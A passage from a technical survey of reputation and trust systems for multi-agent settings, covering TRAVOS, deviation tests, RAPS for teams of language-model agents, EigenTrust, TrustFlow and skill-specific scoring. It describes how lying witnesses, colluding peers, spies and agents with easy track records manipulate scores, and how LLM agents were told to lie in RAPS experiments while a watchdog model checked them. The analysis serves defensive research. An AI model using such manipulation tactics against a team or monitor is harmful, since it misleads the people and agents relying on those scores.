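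2. Look up the earlier occasions when this witness gave a report in the same fifth and the agent then dealt with the candidate. Count the successes and failures in those dealings.
3. Take the beta distribution for these counts. The share of it that lies within the fifth is the witness's accuracy, a number between 0 and 1.
4. Pull the mean and standard deviation of the report towards those of a flat distribution, which represents no information. An accuracy of 1 leaves the report as it is, and an accuracy of 0 makes it worthless.
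5. Convert the result back into successes and failures, and add them to the agent's own counts.

For example, a witness reports 45 successes in 50 jobs. In the past, when the witness gave a score between 0.8 and 1, the agent then saw nine successes and one failure. The witness's accuracy is therefore 0.68, and its report counts as about 7.4 successes and 1.7 failures. If the agent has no history with the witness, the accuracy is 0.2, because the interval from 0.8 to 1 covers a fifth of the scale. The report then counts as 0.9 successes and 0.4 failures.

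This discount also protects the agent against inflated numbers. Teacy and colleagues describe a candidate with a score of 0.66 from about 800 pooled dealings. One report claiming 10,000 dealings, half of them failures, would pull the score down to 0.51. If the witness had an accuracy of 0.68, the discount would count the 10,000 dealings as about 24.

Teacy and colleagues simulated 101 candidates, with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 20 witnesses. The liars among the witnesses turned their reports upside down, so that a candidate with a rate of 0.9 appeared to have a rate of 0.1. The measure was the average error of the scores, which is about 0.25 for an agent that always guesses 0.5. When half the witnesses lied, TRAVOS did better than this guess. It also did better than a version of the beta reputation system that ignores reports far from the average. When all the witnesses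 lied, both methods did worse than guessing, but TRAVOS was less badly affected and improved as it gained experience. (TRAVOS only learns to ignore such liars. A witness that always reports the opposite of the truth is actually as informative as an honest one, if the agent knows to reverse its reports.)

The version that ignores outlying reports did slightly better in one case, when all the witnesses were honest but imprecise and the agent had fewer than ten past dealings with each. Their reports were as likely to be too high as too low, so the average was still a good estimate.

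Asking witnesses can temporarily make an agent's scores less accurate than its own experience alone. This happened when half the witnesses lied and the agent had only ten past dealings with each, but not when it had 20. An agent therefore needs time to build a record of its witnesses before their reports are much use. It can then use that record to weigh their reports on any candidate they know, including those it has never dealt with. TRAVOS also assumes that candidates' behavior never changes. Teacy and colleagues measured the error of the scores, not how often an agent picked the best partner.

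### The deviation test

TRAVOS can judge a witness only after the agent has itself dealt with the candidate. Buchegger and Le Boudec wanted a check that works as soon as a report arrives. They studied networks of wireless devices that forward each other's messages, where a device needs to find out quickly which others are misbehaving.

Each device keeps three records about another device, each a pair of counts that starts at (1, 1). The first covers what the device has seen the other do. The second covers the other device's overall reputation, which also includes reports from witnesses. The third covers the other device's honesty as a witness. Honesty has its own record because a device can forward messages well and still lie about others. In all three records the first count is for bad events, so the mean estimates the probability of misbehaviour or false reports.

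When a report comes in, the device compares the reported misbehaviour rate with its own current estimate. The report fails the test if the two differ by at least a fixed limit, d. The device ignores a failed report unless the witness already has a good record for honesty. It multiplies the counts in any report it accepts by a small weight, 0.1 in the simulations, and adds them to the candidate's reputation. Whether or not it accepts the report, it records whether the witness passed the test.

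Suppose d is 0.3 and the device's counts for a candidate are (2, 8), which give an estimated misbehaviour rate of 0.20. A report of (6, 4) implies a rate of 0.60 and fails. A report of (4, 6) implies 0.40 and passes, which changes the counts to (2.4, 8.6) and the estimate to 0.22. A liar can therefore pass by staying just inside the limit, but each lie shifts the estimate only slightly.

The most useful reports are those that differ from what the agent already believes, and these are the most likely to fail the test. The first witness to see a reliable device go wrong will fail it. Buchegger and Le Boudec recognise this, so they do not punish a witness for deviating, beyond giving its reports less influence. The test is also awkward with strangers, for whom the starting estimate is 0.5. With d at 0.3, a report of 19 good outcomes in 20 would fail, though an agent wants exactly this sort of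 evidence about a stranger.

A witness can get such a report accepted if it is trusted, which means that its estimated rate of false reports is below a threshold (0.25 in the simulations). Three passes in a row are enough to earn this trust if we ignore the gradual fading of old evidence. (The text at one point gives the threshold as 0.75 for an agent willing to accept deviations in 25% of cases, but by the paper's own definitions it should be 0.25.) A witness can exploit this exception by building up trust with true reports, or by repeating what others say, and then lying. Fading limits the damage because recent failures count for more than old passes.

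In simulations with 50 devices, witness reports considerably reduced the time well-behaved devices needed to identify all the misbehaving ones. Buchegger and Le Boudec also report few false accusations in populations where 10%, 50% or 90% of the devices were untrustworthy. A later mathematical study, *Analysis of a Reputation System for Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks with Liars*, found that with this protection, lying affects reputations only above a certain threshold.

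### RAPS: the deviation test among language models

RAPS, the system in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, brings this design to teams of language-model agents. Each agent declares what it can do, such as solve mathematical problems or check code. When an agent produces a message, a matching step passes it to the agents whose declared roles best fit the message. The sender then uses another call to the language model, called a "watchdog", to judge what the receiver does with the message. The verdict is 0 if the work is useful and consistent, and 1 if the watchdog finds a fault, such as a factual error.

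As in the older design, an agent keeps three beta ratings of each peer. They cover the work the agent has judged itself, the peer's honesty as a witness, and the peer's overall reputation, which combines the agent's own verdicts with the testimony it has accepted. The agent multiplies old counts by 0.9 at each update.

RAPS improves the deviation test by dividing the gap between the two estimates by their combined uncertainty, √(variance of the report + variance of the agent's belief). Suppose a report has counts of (1, 9), which give an estimate of 0.1, and the agent's own estimate is 0.5. The result is 1.3 if the agent knows nothing about the peer and has counts of (1, 1), and 2.8 if the agent has counts of (10, 10). With a limit of 2, the agent accepts the report if the peer is a stranger and rejects it if it knows the peer well. The older test would treat both cases alike.

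The printed definitions are inconsistent about whether a high rating is good or bad. A verdict of 1 means misbehaviour and goes into the first count, so a high mean should be bad. This fits the settings, in which agents pass messages only to peers rated *below* 0.7. The text, however, describes the ratings as measures of reliability and credibility. More seriously, it says that agents accept a witness whose honesty rating is *at or above* a threshold. Failed deviation tests raise that rating, so the rule, taken literally, would favour the witnesses that fail most often. Buchegger and Le Boudec trust a witness when its rating is below the threshold, so the inequality in RAPS is probably a misprint. The experiments may have used the correct version, but anyone who implements the system from the paper should reverse the inequality.

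The main test used 153 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. To create adversaries, the experimenters replaced some agents' instructions with orders to lie. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Team | RAPS | RAPS without reputation | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 honest | 88.2 | 86.9 | 86.3 |
| 4 honest, 1 adversarial | 87.6 | 83.7 | 81.7 |
| 3 honest, 2 adversarial | 84.3 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
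| 2 honest, 3 adversarial | 83.0 | 33.3 | 32.0 |
| 5 honest, 5 adversarial | 86.3 | 53.6 | 52.9 |

Reputation prevented the damage from three liars, who made up most of the team, but the team did no better than one honest agent. Accuracy rose from 33.3% to 83.0%, which a single agent also scored by reasoning step by step. In a team without liars, reputation added 1.3 points, or two questions out of 153, which could easily be chance. The gains without liars were similarly small on two other tests, at 0.9 points for school mathematics and 0.8 for programming.

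It is less clear that *asking witnesses* contributed to this gain. Witness reports are optional in RAPS, the printed algorithm leaves them out, and no experiment compares the system with and without them. Even the memory of past behaviour may have contributed little. The algorithm starts every question with fresh records and allows at most five rounds. A peer's rating starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.68 after one fault and 0.77 after two, so an agent has to catch the same peer twice before excluding it. In the paper's worked example, the team discards a liar's answer after a single fault. Much of the gain may therefore come from the watchdog checking each answer immediately, and the version without reputation appears to lack the watchdog too.

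The adversaries were also easy to catch because they were instructed to lie all the time. The paper reports no results for agents that work well but give false testimony about others, which is the case the deviation test is for. RAPS also has a cold start problem, because adversaries can do harm before the agents have enough evidence to exclude them. The paper suggests carrying ratings over from earlier sessions, or starting with lower trust in agents whose roles or tools are risky.

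The running time of RAPS on MMLU stayed roughly stable as the team grew, and its accuracy rose. With 20 agents, two rival methods that search for a good team structure in advance needed over two hours. RAPS needs no such search and passes each message to at most three agents, however many there are. The timings do not show how much of the work went into reputation. With the witness step included, each judgement would also require messages to other agents.

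## The view that everyone should use one shared score

When agents ask one another about possible partners, they often repeat the same searches. In FIRE, one search can reach 62 agents, and the next agent with the same question has to start its own. If everyone's ratings instead go into one score per candidate that all agents can read, an agent choosing a partner only has to look up the scores. New agents can use them as well as established ones.

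A shared score also discourages cheating. A seller that meets each buyer only once loses nothing by cheating if buyers keep their experiences to themselves. *Reputation Systems* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000) describes how eBay buyers rated each seller 1, 0 or −1, and the running total appeared next to the seller's name, so even a buyer who never returned could affect the seller's later sales. The paper also cites Akerlof's argument that when buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad, they refuse to pay full price, good sellers leave, and eventually only the worst remain. Visible ratings let good sellers charge more, so they stay.

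eBay's own records partly support this view. Using data from 1999, Resnick and Zeckhauser, in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, found that feedback profiles did predict later performance. But the single total that eBay displayed, positives minus negatives, was far from the best predictor available.

A recent experiment with language-model agents was less favourable. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, had 18 agents running DeepSeek-V3, by now an older model, barter goods for 200 rounds. Programmed cheats joined from round 51. Honest agents earned an average of 1,105 points with a public score, and 1,209 with only messages and their own records. The score started at 1.0, so every cheat arrived with a perfect reputation. This may partly explain the gap, but the agents with the public score were already behind, at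 283 points to 318, before the first cheat arrived. When agents with the public score could also cut ties with low scorers and link up with high scorers, they earned 1,352. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may account for some of the differences. Each agent also had only seven to nine trading partners at the start, few enough to get to know without a public score.

### EigenTrust

A plain average of everyone's ratings gives liars as much influence as honest agents. EigenTrust gives more weight to ratings from agents that themselves have high scores. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for file-sharing networks, where some users offered fake files. It works as follows:

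1. Each agent i subtracts its bad dealings with agent j from its good ones. The result is the local rating sᵢⱼ.
2. The agent replaces negative ratings with zero and divides each rating by the total, so that cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σⱼ max(sᵢⱼ, 0). Each agent therefore has one unit of trust to share out, however many dealings it reports.
3. The designers name a few pre-trusted agents, which they believe to be reliable from the start. The list p divides one unit of trust among them and gives everyone else zero. An agent that has no positive ratings to give uses p as its own ratings.
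4. The scores t start equal to p. The system then repeats the update t ← (1 − a)Cᵀt + a·p until they stop changing.

C is the table of all the cᵢⱼ, with one row for each rater. Multiplying the current scores by its transpose, Cᵀ, adds up the trust each agent receives, weighted by each rater's score. The constant a, between 0 and 1, is the share of trust that returns to the pre-trusted agents in every round. The scores always add up to 1.

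Kamvar and colleagues also explain the scores by picturing someone who wanders through the network. At each step, the wanderer jumps to a pre-trusted agent with probability a. Otherwise, the wanderer moves from the current agent i to an agent j that i trusts, with probability cᵢⱼ. An agent's score is the share of time that the wanderer spends with it in the long run.

In an example with four agents, P is pre-trusted, Q is honest, and R and S collude to inflate each other's scores.

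| Rater | Reported dealings | Local ratings | Share of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q: 9 good, 1 bad; R: 3 good, 1 bad | Q: 8; R: 2 | Q: 0.8; R: 0.2 |
| Q | P: 6 good; R: 1 good, 4 bad | P: 6; R: −3 | P: 1 |
| R | S: 100 good (invented) | S: 100 | S: 1 |
| S | R: 100 good (invented) | R: 100 | R: 1 |

The invented dealings count for no more than Q's six real ones. But step 2 also erases Q's bad experience with R.

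With a = 0.2, the new scores are 0.8 × Q + 0.2 for P, 0.8 × 0.8 × P for Q, 0.8 × (0.2 × P + S) for R, and 0.8 × R for S. The starting scores do not affect the final result, so this example starts with equal scores to make the effect of a clearer. The last column gives the combined score of R and S if a is zero, meaning that no trust returns to P automatically.

| Round | P | Q | R | S | R and S together, if a = 0 |
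|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.200 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.328 | 0.256 | 0.224 | 0.192 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 0.210 | 0.206 | 0.179 | 0.640 |
| 4 | 0.368 | 0.259 | 0.208 | 0.165 | 0.680 |
| Final | 0.410 | 0.262 | 0.182 | 0.146 | 1.000 |

If a is zero, R and S receive some of P's trust in every round and never give any back, so they end up with all the trust. With a = 0.2, their combined share falls to 33%, which is still a lot given that all of it comes from R's three good dealings with P. At 0.1 the pair would have 51%, and at 0.5 only 12.5%, but P would then have 62.5%, largely because the designers chose P.

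EigenTrust scores are also relative. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that two agents with equal ratings could both be excellent or both mediocre, so an agent that delegates only to candidates above some standard, such as a 0.85 success rate, cannot use the scores to decide. The local ratings also favor candidates with longer records. If one agent had dealt with the three candidates from the first section, whose records were 9 of 10, 45 of 50 and 2 of 2, it would give them 0.16, 0.80 and 0.04 of its trust. The candidate with 45 successes would get five times as much as the one with nine, though both succeeded 90% of the time.

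### The original simulations

Kamvar and colleagues simulated networks with 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, and varying numbers of malicious peers. The malicious peers sent only fake files and rated one another highly. When they made up 40% of the network, about 87% of downloads were fake if users chose peers at random, and about 10% if they used EigenTrust. Most of the remaining fakes came from good peers, which sent a fake file by mistake 5% of the time. In a network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

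EigenTrust did less well against cleverer attackers. It assumes that an agent that does good work also rates others honestly, whereas Buchegger and Le Boudec keep a separate record for honesty. Malicious peers can exploit this by using some of their group as spies, which send good files but give their trust to the peers that send fakes. In the simulations, the spies had to send about 400 good files for the group to achieve 5,000 fake downloads. Without spies, malicious peers that mixed good files with fakes had to send more than 1,000 good files to achieve the same number. *Applicability of Trust Management Algorithm in C2C services* (2023) reports similar weaknesses in services that consumers sell to one another. EigenTrust gave the simplest attackers scores near zero, but attackers that sometimes behaved well, or had help from spies, quickly gained higher scores.

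### Choosing in proportion to score

If all agents pick the candidate with the highest shared score, they all pick the same one. That candidate may get more work than it can handle, and its growing record makes it even more likely to be chosen. Newcomers then face the cold start problem with every agent at once.

Kamvar and colleagues saw this in a network of 20 good peers. When users always downloaded from the available peer with the highest score, one peer was on course to handle virtually every download of the files it held. A different peer ended up with the highest score in each run, although all 20 were equally reliable.

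Their remedy is to choose at random, with probabilities proportional to the scores. If the candidates' scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, they get 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% of the work. The system also reserves a 10% chance for candidates with a score of zero so that newcomers can prove themselves, though an attacker can flood this reserve with new identities. With this rule, the busiest of the 20 peers supplied 8% of downloads, where an equal share would be 5%. Users downloaded no more fake files than when they always chose the top score, probably because malicious peers had very low scores and users could try another peer after a bad download.

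Proportional choice works less well when bad candidates have substantial scores. In the four-agent example, Q would give 56% of its jobs to P and 44% to R and S, whereas it would give every job to P if it always chose the top score. Spreading the work this way therefore makes selection somewhat less accurate.

Another remedy is to change the score itself. *Ratings Design and Barriers to Entry* (Vellodi, 2026) models a market with fixed prices in which firms decide whether to enter. In an earlier version of the paper, consumers queue at the highest-rated firms when the ratings include every review. Vellodi finds that suppressing reviews of highly rated firms encourages newcomers to enter and makes consumers better off. The shared score then contains less information, but choosing by it protects established firms less.

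### TrustFlow

A single number cannot show that an agent is good at medicine and bad at coding. TrustFlow, by Seliuchenko (2026), in *TrustFlow*, passes reputation from agent to agent much as EigenTrust does, but replaces the number with a vector, in this case a list of 384 numbers. The vector is in the same space as text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts on similar subjects point in similar directions. The direction of an agent's vector shows its field, and the length shows how much reputation it has. The update is

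R[j] ← α Σᵢ w(i→j) f(R[i], eᵢⱼ) + (1 − α)T[j] + C[j].

R[i] is the vector of an agent i that has dealt with agent j, and eᵢⱼ is the embedding of what their dealings were about, scaled to length 1. The weight w(i→j) is j's share of agent i's dealings, with paid jobs counting three times as much. The constant α is 0.85, and 1 − α serves the same purpose as EigenTrust's a. Each agent j has a starting vector T[j], based on its own public content, which replaces EigenTrust's pre-trusted agents. C[j], which is unrelated to EigenTrust's table C, adds outside evidence such as endorsements.

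The function f determines what kind of reputation passes along. Seliuchenko tests several versions. One of them, projection, is f(R, e) = max(0, R·e)e, where R·e is the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose there are only two topics, and the hiring agent has a reputation of 0.9 in medicine and 0.1 in coding. Before weighting, the agent passes on 0.9 in medicine for a medical job and 0.1 in coding for a coding job. But for a mixed job with e = (0.6, 0.8), it passes on 0.37 in medicine and 0.50 in coding, which is five times its own coding reputation. Another version, squared gating, multiplies each entry of R by the square of the matching entry of e. For the mixed job, the agent would then pass on 0.32 in medicine and 0.06 in coding, which seems more sensible.

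To find a partner, an agent embeds its request as a vector q and ranks the candidates by R[j]·q. Seliuchenko tested this with 50 agents in eight fields and ten requests, measuring the share of the top five candidates who worked mainly in the right field. With data from 70 dealings with readable content and 612 without, projection scored 78% and squared gating 72%. Using only readable dealings, projection scored 68% with 70 of them and 78% with 156. A third version, which passes on the whole vector in proportion to how well the job matches it, rose from 74% to 88%, and reached 98% when candidates' secondary fields also counted. Four kinds of attack by malicious or colluding agents reduced projection's original 78% by at most four points.

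Ten requests with five places each make 50 places, so the four points amount to two places. More importantly, the test measures whether candidates work in the right field, not whether they do good work. Each agent's starting vector already describes its field. The 78% came from a version that rescales every vector to length 1 in each round, which discards how much reputation the agent has. Without this rescaling, projection scored 72%. Seliuchenko compares only versions of TrustFlow, so the results do not show whether TrustFlow chooses better partners than a single score combined with an ordinary search for the right field.

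### Who picks the pre-trusted agents?

Kamvar and colleagues call pre-trusted peers essential and suggest choosing a very small number, such as the network's designers. *Trust beyond reputation* (2011) objects that these peers become targets for attack and that nothing guarantees they will stay trustworthy. In the four-agent example, if R were pre-trusted by mistake alongside P, with half of p each, the combined score of R and S would double from 33% to 66%, and R would rank first.

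One defence is to keep the pre-trusted agents secret, since only they need to know their status. But somebody still has to choose them, and current systems do so in different ways. Karma3 Labs' *Profile Ranking Algorithms* describes a ranking of profiles on the social network Farcaster that starts from more than 70 "influencers and VIPs". Being well known does not make these people reliable. *TrustChain Trust* (2026), a draft internet standard, gives well-known identities a fixed trust score of 1.0. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, lets administrators endorse the starting agents. It combines the EigenTrust score with a beta score, which limits the damage from a bad choice of starting agents.

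Giving everyone equal trust at the start does not solve the problem. Karma3 Labs' *Seed Trust & Confidence* warns that this gives less protection against fake identities, and there is a proof that fake identities can be used to game scores that treat all agents alike. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that many practical fixes for reputation systems amount to creating trusted authorities, which is awkward for systems that are supposed to work without any.

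Karma3 Labs' personalised ranking avoids a central choice by starting from the user's own profile. But users then see different scores, and a user that has not yet rated or followed anyone has little to start from. Personalised ranking therefore lacks one of the main advantages of a shared score, its immediate usefulness to new users.

### When agents want different things

Suppose half the agents in a market need fast translations and half need accurate ones. A quick but careless candidate satisfies 95% of the requests for speed and 55% of the requests for accuracy, for an overall success rate of 75%. A rival that satisfies 80% of both kinds ranks higher. Agents that need speed but follow the shared score choose the rival and get 15 fewer successes in every 100 jobs.

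In *Controversial Users Demand Local Trust Metrics*, Massa and Avesani found this kind of disagreement on Epinions, a site where users reviewed products and said which other users they trusted. A significant share of users were trusted by many and distrusted by many others, so no single score could be right for everyone. Massa and Avesani favour scores that depend on who is asking. In *Trust Metrics on Controversial Users* (2007), they acknowledge that shared scores can lead to a tyranny of the majority and personal ones to echo chambers.

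Kamvar and colleagues address this by letting each agent mix the shared scores t with its own ratings c, using d·t + (1 − d)·c, where d is between 0 and 1. In the four-agent example, Q's own ratings assign all its trust to P. With d = 0.5 and proportional choice, P's share of Q's jobs rises from 56% to 81%, and R's falls from 25% to 10%. This helps agents that have dealt with the candidates before, but a newcomer still has only the shared score. Separate scores for speed and accuracy would help newcomers too, as long as raters say which of the two they wanted. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) goes further and proposes replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials for particular kinds of work.

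### Who keeps the record?

Whoever keeps a shared record can decide who may use it and how to calculate the score. Resnick and colleagues report that Amazon at first let users import their eBay ratings, but stopped after eBay protested that the ratings were its property. Sellers who moved to Amazon then had to start again without a reputation. The keeper could also change scores without anyone noticing, or lose them all if its system failed.

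EigenTrust can run without a central keeper because several peers calculate each agent's score and settle disagreements by majority vote. Kamvar and colleagues warn that a coordinated group making up more than 40% of the network could influence the result. They did not test this, because they assumed in their simulations that the scores were calculated correctly.

A registry can also publish the ratings and leave the scoring to whoever uses them. ERC-8004, a standard for agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain, takes this approach. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that the standard's registry makes feedback public but calculates no official score. No keeper can then impose a formula or lock users in. But each agent has to choose its own formula or rely on a company that calculates scores, and two agents reading the same feedback may rank the candidates differently.

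## The view that trust must be scored skill by skill

A single score, whether private or shared, averages a candidate's record over all its past work. But an agent that is excellent at one task may be useless at another, so its average can lead other agents to assign it work it cannot do. TrustFlow, for example, uses vectors to try to separate different fields within a shared score. A simpler solution is to give each candidate a separate score for each skill.

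Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, describe a marketplace in which two agents bid to audit a smart contract that handles $10 million. One of them, the debugger, has done 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate. The other, the auditor, has done only 50 debugging jobs, at 88%, but also 30 security audits, at 85%. Their beta scores are:

| Agent | All jobs | Audits only |
|---|---|---|
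| Debugger | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Auditor | 0.86 | 0.83 |

If the client goes by the score for all jobs, it gives the audit to an agent that has never done one.

Separate scores may not be enough. Suppose the debugger has also passed ten audits, but only automated scanners checked the results. Its audit score is 11/12, or 0.92, and it wins again. AgentReputation therefore keeps a "reputation card" for each type of work, which also records how thoroughly each result was checked, and gives weakly checked results less weight. Chishti and colleagues rank expert review above automated tests, and automated tests above static analysis (examining code without running it), but this ranking doesn't set the exact weights. In this example, the auditor wins only if an audit checked by a scanner counts for less than about 38% of one checked by an expert. Chishti and colleagues leave measuring these weights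 to future work and have not tested the design in experiments.

### Less evidence for each score

Separate scores are less certain because each rests on fewer jobs. A candidate that has succeeded in 40 of 50 jobs has a beta score of 0.79, with a standard deviation of 0.06. If the jobs are spread evenly over ten skills, a typical record for one skill is 4 successes in 5 jobs. This gives a score of 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.16, which is too uncertain to tell a good candidate from a mediocre one.

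Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, accept this disadvantage. When two agents write contradictory claims to a shared memory, their system decides which to keep based partly on each agent's record in the relevant field. An agent with an excellent record in coding always starts at 0.5 in medicine. Jlassi and colleagues argue that this prevents the agent from overriding a medical specialist and limits the trust a compromised agent can build up.

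For high-stakes decisions, they replace the success rate with the lower end of its 95% Wilson confidence interval, which accounts for small samples. This lower bound is 0.34 for 2 successes in 2 jobs, 0.60 for 9 in 10, and 0.79 for 45 in 50. An agent new to a field therefore needs a substantial record there before it counts as trustworthy.

On Jlassi and colleagues' synthetic benchmark, the system decided 58% of cases and got 69% of those right. With every agent's trust fixed at 0.5, it decided only 33% and got 63% of those right. The trust records were useful, but Jlassi and colleagues did not test a version that shares trust between fields, so the experiment does not show that keeping fields strictly separate is best.

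### Borrowing from related skills

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, study a compromise in which a candidate's record in related skills also counts, but usually for less. The score of candidate i for skill k is

τᵢₖ = Σₗ Wₖₗ nᵢₗ oᵢₗ / Σₗ Wₖₗ nᵢₗ.

Here nᵢₗ is the number of jobs the candidate has done in skill l, and oᵢₗ is its average result on them, from 0 to 1. The weight Wₖₗ is how much evidence from skill l counts in judging skill k, and it is always 1 for a skill's own evidence.

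Suppose a candidate has succeeded in 1 of 2 bill-splitting jobs, 18 of 20 payment jobs and 2 of 10 music jobs. The choosing agent needs someone to split a bill, and considers payments a related skill but not music. The weights determine the result:

| Version | Weight of payments | Weight of music | Score for bill splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Global | 1 | 1 | 21/32 = 0.66 |
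| Conditional | 0.1 | 0 | (1 + 1.8)/(2 + 2) = 0.70 |

The independent score uses only relevant evidence but is based on just two jobs. The global score uses all 32 jobs, but the poor record in music lowers it for no good reason. The conditional score gives related skills a weight of 0.1, which Xia and Wang call β, so the 20 payment jobs count as two extra bill-splitting jobs.

In the conditional version, someone has to decide in advance which skills are related. Xia and Wang also test an adaptive version that estimates this from the data. It multiplies β by the correlation between two skills across all candidates, and ignores negative correlations. If candidates that are good at payments also tend to be good at splitting bills, payments count for more in the score for splitting bills.

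### When borrowing helps

To compare the versions, Xia and Wang measure the average loss from choosing the candidate with the highest score for each of the K skills:

regret = (1/K) Σₖ (success rate of the best candidate for skill k − success rate of the chosen one).

Both are true rates. If all skills are equally in demand, this is the average loss per task, unlike the regret of the bandit methods.

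The simulation used 12 agents with four skills in two related groups, and ran 500 trials for each setting. When the agents differed widely and had done one job in each skill, conditional scores reduced regret by about 40% compared with independent scores, from 0.176 to 0.107. This advantage disappeared as the number of jobs per skill grew. When the agents were much alike, a single global score was good enough. Conditional scores therefore help most when candidates are specialised, their skills are related and there is little evidence about each skill.

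A small amount of borrowing gives most of the benefit. In one series of simulations, regret fell from 0.160 without borrowing to 0.109 at β = 0.1, and higher values of β reduced it little further. Borrowing probably works mainly as a tie-breaker. After a single pass-or-fail job, an agent's own score is either 0 or 1, so many agents tie for first place. Even a small β then ranks the tied agents that also succeeded at a related skill above the rest.

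Borrowing helps only when the skills are related. When they were unrelated, the conditional version did slightly worse (by 0.018) than the alternative without borrowing. The adaptive version avoided this loss because it stopped borrowing when it found no correlation.

### Tests with language-model agents

Xia and Wang then looked for specialisation among real agents. They used published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps and a program checks the outcome. Each of the 14 agents combined an older language model, such as GPT-4o, with a scaffold, the software that organises the model's work. Every agent had attempted the same 168 tasks, which Xia and Wang sorted into seven skills by the main app involved.

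| Who does the work | Average score | Share of tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Best single agent | 0.743 | 0.488 |
| Best agent for each app | 0.784 | 0.542 |
| Best agent for each task | 0.933 | 0.798 |

Different agents were best at phone, payment and music tasks, so one global score could not identify the best agent for each. The figure for each task is an ideal, since nobody can know in advance which agent will do best on it.

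The gain of 0.041 from choosing by app is small and probably overestimated. Xia and Wang used the same results to choose the best agent for each app and to measure its performance. This method can never show a loss, and it favors agents that were lucky. With 24 tasks per app, a completion rate near one half has a standard error of about 0.10, nearly twice the gain of 0.054 in completed tasks.

They repeated the comparison on three subsets of the tasks, sorted by difficulty, and on a separate, harder test with 380 tasks:

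| Tasks | Results per agent and app | Correlation between skills | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 24.0 | 0.79 | 0.041 |
| Difficulty 1 | 11.4 | 0.56 | 0.063 |
| Difficulty 2 | 12.0 | 0.62 | 0.089 |
| Difficulty 3 | 9.0 | 0.68 | 0.059 |
| Harder test | 47.5 | 0.82 | 0.010 |

Xia and Wang attribute the differences to correlation. If the same agents are good at everything, separate scores add little. But the gain was smallest where there was the most data, and luck would produce a similar pattern. To separate the two explanations, one could choose the agents on half of the tasks and measure their performance on the other half. The figures also don't measure the effect of borrowing, since they compare only the best agents overall, for each app and for each task.

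*Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) avoids the problem of hindsight because its system makes each choice before it learns who was right. The system also needs no list of skills. A language model turns each question into a vector φ of length 1. Each of a candidate's past answers counts as +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong, multiplied by (φ·φ′)², where φ and φ′ are the vectors of the new and old questions. If φ·φ′ is 0.9, the old answer has a weight of 0.81, and if it is 0.3, the weight is only 0.09. An answer's weight also shrinks as it ages.

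Feng and colleagues tested this with three small language models on six benchmarks. Picking a model at random would give 54.9% correct answers, and the best single model scored 57.5%. Choosing the best model for each part of the benchmarks would have given 60.8%, but that requires hindsight. The system scored 60.7% without hindsight, achieving nearly all of the possible gain from choosing by type of question.

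However, it had unusually good evidence because after each question it was told whether each of the three models had been right, whereas an agent that hires one candidate usually sees only that candidate's result. The score is also a sum, not an average, so with ordinary records it would favour good candidates that had done more jobs. In a separate test, Feng and colleagues altered the history so that half of it favoured one model and half another. The memory then lowered accuracy for four of the five language models that used it to choose among answers.

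### How an easy skill can carry an incompetent agent

Borrowing also allows an agent to gain trust in a skill that it lacks. Xia and Wang added an agent to the AppWorld data that had a perfect record in note-taking but no record or ability in phone tasks. Among the honest agents, the correlation between the two skills was 0.86, so borrowing seemed justified. With β = 0.1, the incompetent agent got all the phone tasks, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94. (This must be the regret for phone tasks alone. Averaged over seven skills, failure in one of them could add at most 1/7.)

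Limiting the number of easy jobs that count does not help. Suppose the agent has done B easy jobs with an average result of o, and none in the target skill. Its score for the target skill is

(β × B × o) / (β × B) = o.

B and β cancel out, so the agent gets a score of 1 for phone tasks whether it has done one perfect note-taking job or a thousand. Reducing β makes no difference unless it is zero. The adaptive version fails too, because the two skills really are correlated among honest agents. Verifying the agent's record doesn't help either, because all of it is true.

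The cancellation depends on the formula having no starting assumption like the imaginary success and failure in the beta score. If these were added, one perfect easy job at β = 0.1 would raise the score only from 0.50 to 0.52, and 24 such jobs would raise it to 0.77. Limits on volume would then have some effect, though Xia and Wang do not test this.

The defence that worked in the tests was to refuse borrowing to any agent without a direct record in the target skill, which brought regret back to 0. An incompetent agent can still qualify by attempting a phone task, but its failure then counts in full, while each easy success counts for only a tenth. After one failure, the agent needed 64 easy successes to win the phone tasks again, and after two failures, 64 were not enough.

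This rule also prevents honest newcomers from using borrowed evidence when they have no other. Each candidate first needs a trial job in every skill, so 14 agents and seven skills would require 98 trials. Xia and Wang also assume that a program can check every result. They exclude work such as translation and summarising, where the evidence is usually customers' opinions.

### Borrowing from similar agents

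An agent choosing a partner can also use its past experience with similar agents to judge a newcomer. If agents that run a certain language model have usually produced good translations, a new agent with the same model probably will too. Researchers call such a generalisation a stereotype.

Burnett, Norman and Sycara proposed a method of this kind in 2010 to address the cold start problem. According to *Trust beyond reputation*, the choosing agent trains a decision tree on its past dealings to predict the chance of a good outcome from a candidate's visible features. An agent with no past dealings can ask others for their stereotypes. In *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems* (2013), Burnett and colleagues also use stereotypes to detect unwanted bias in other agents' reports.

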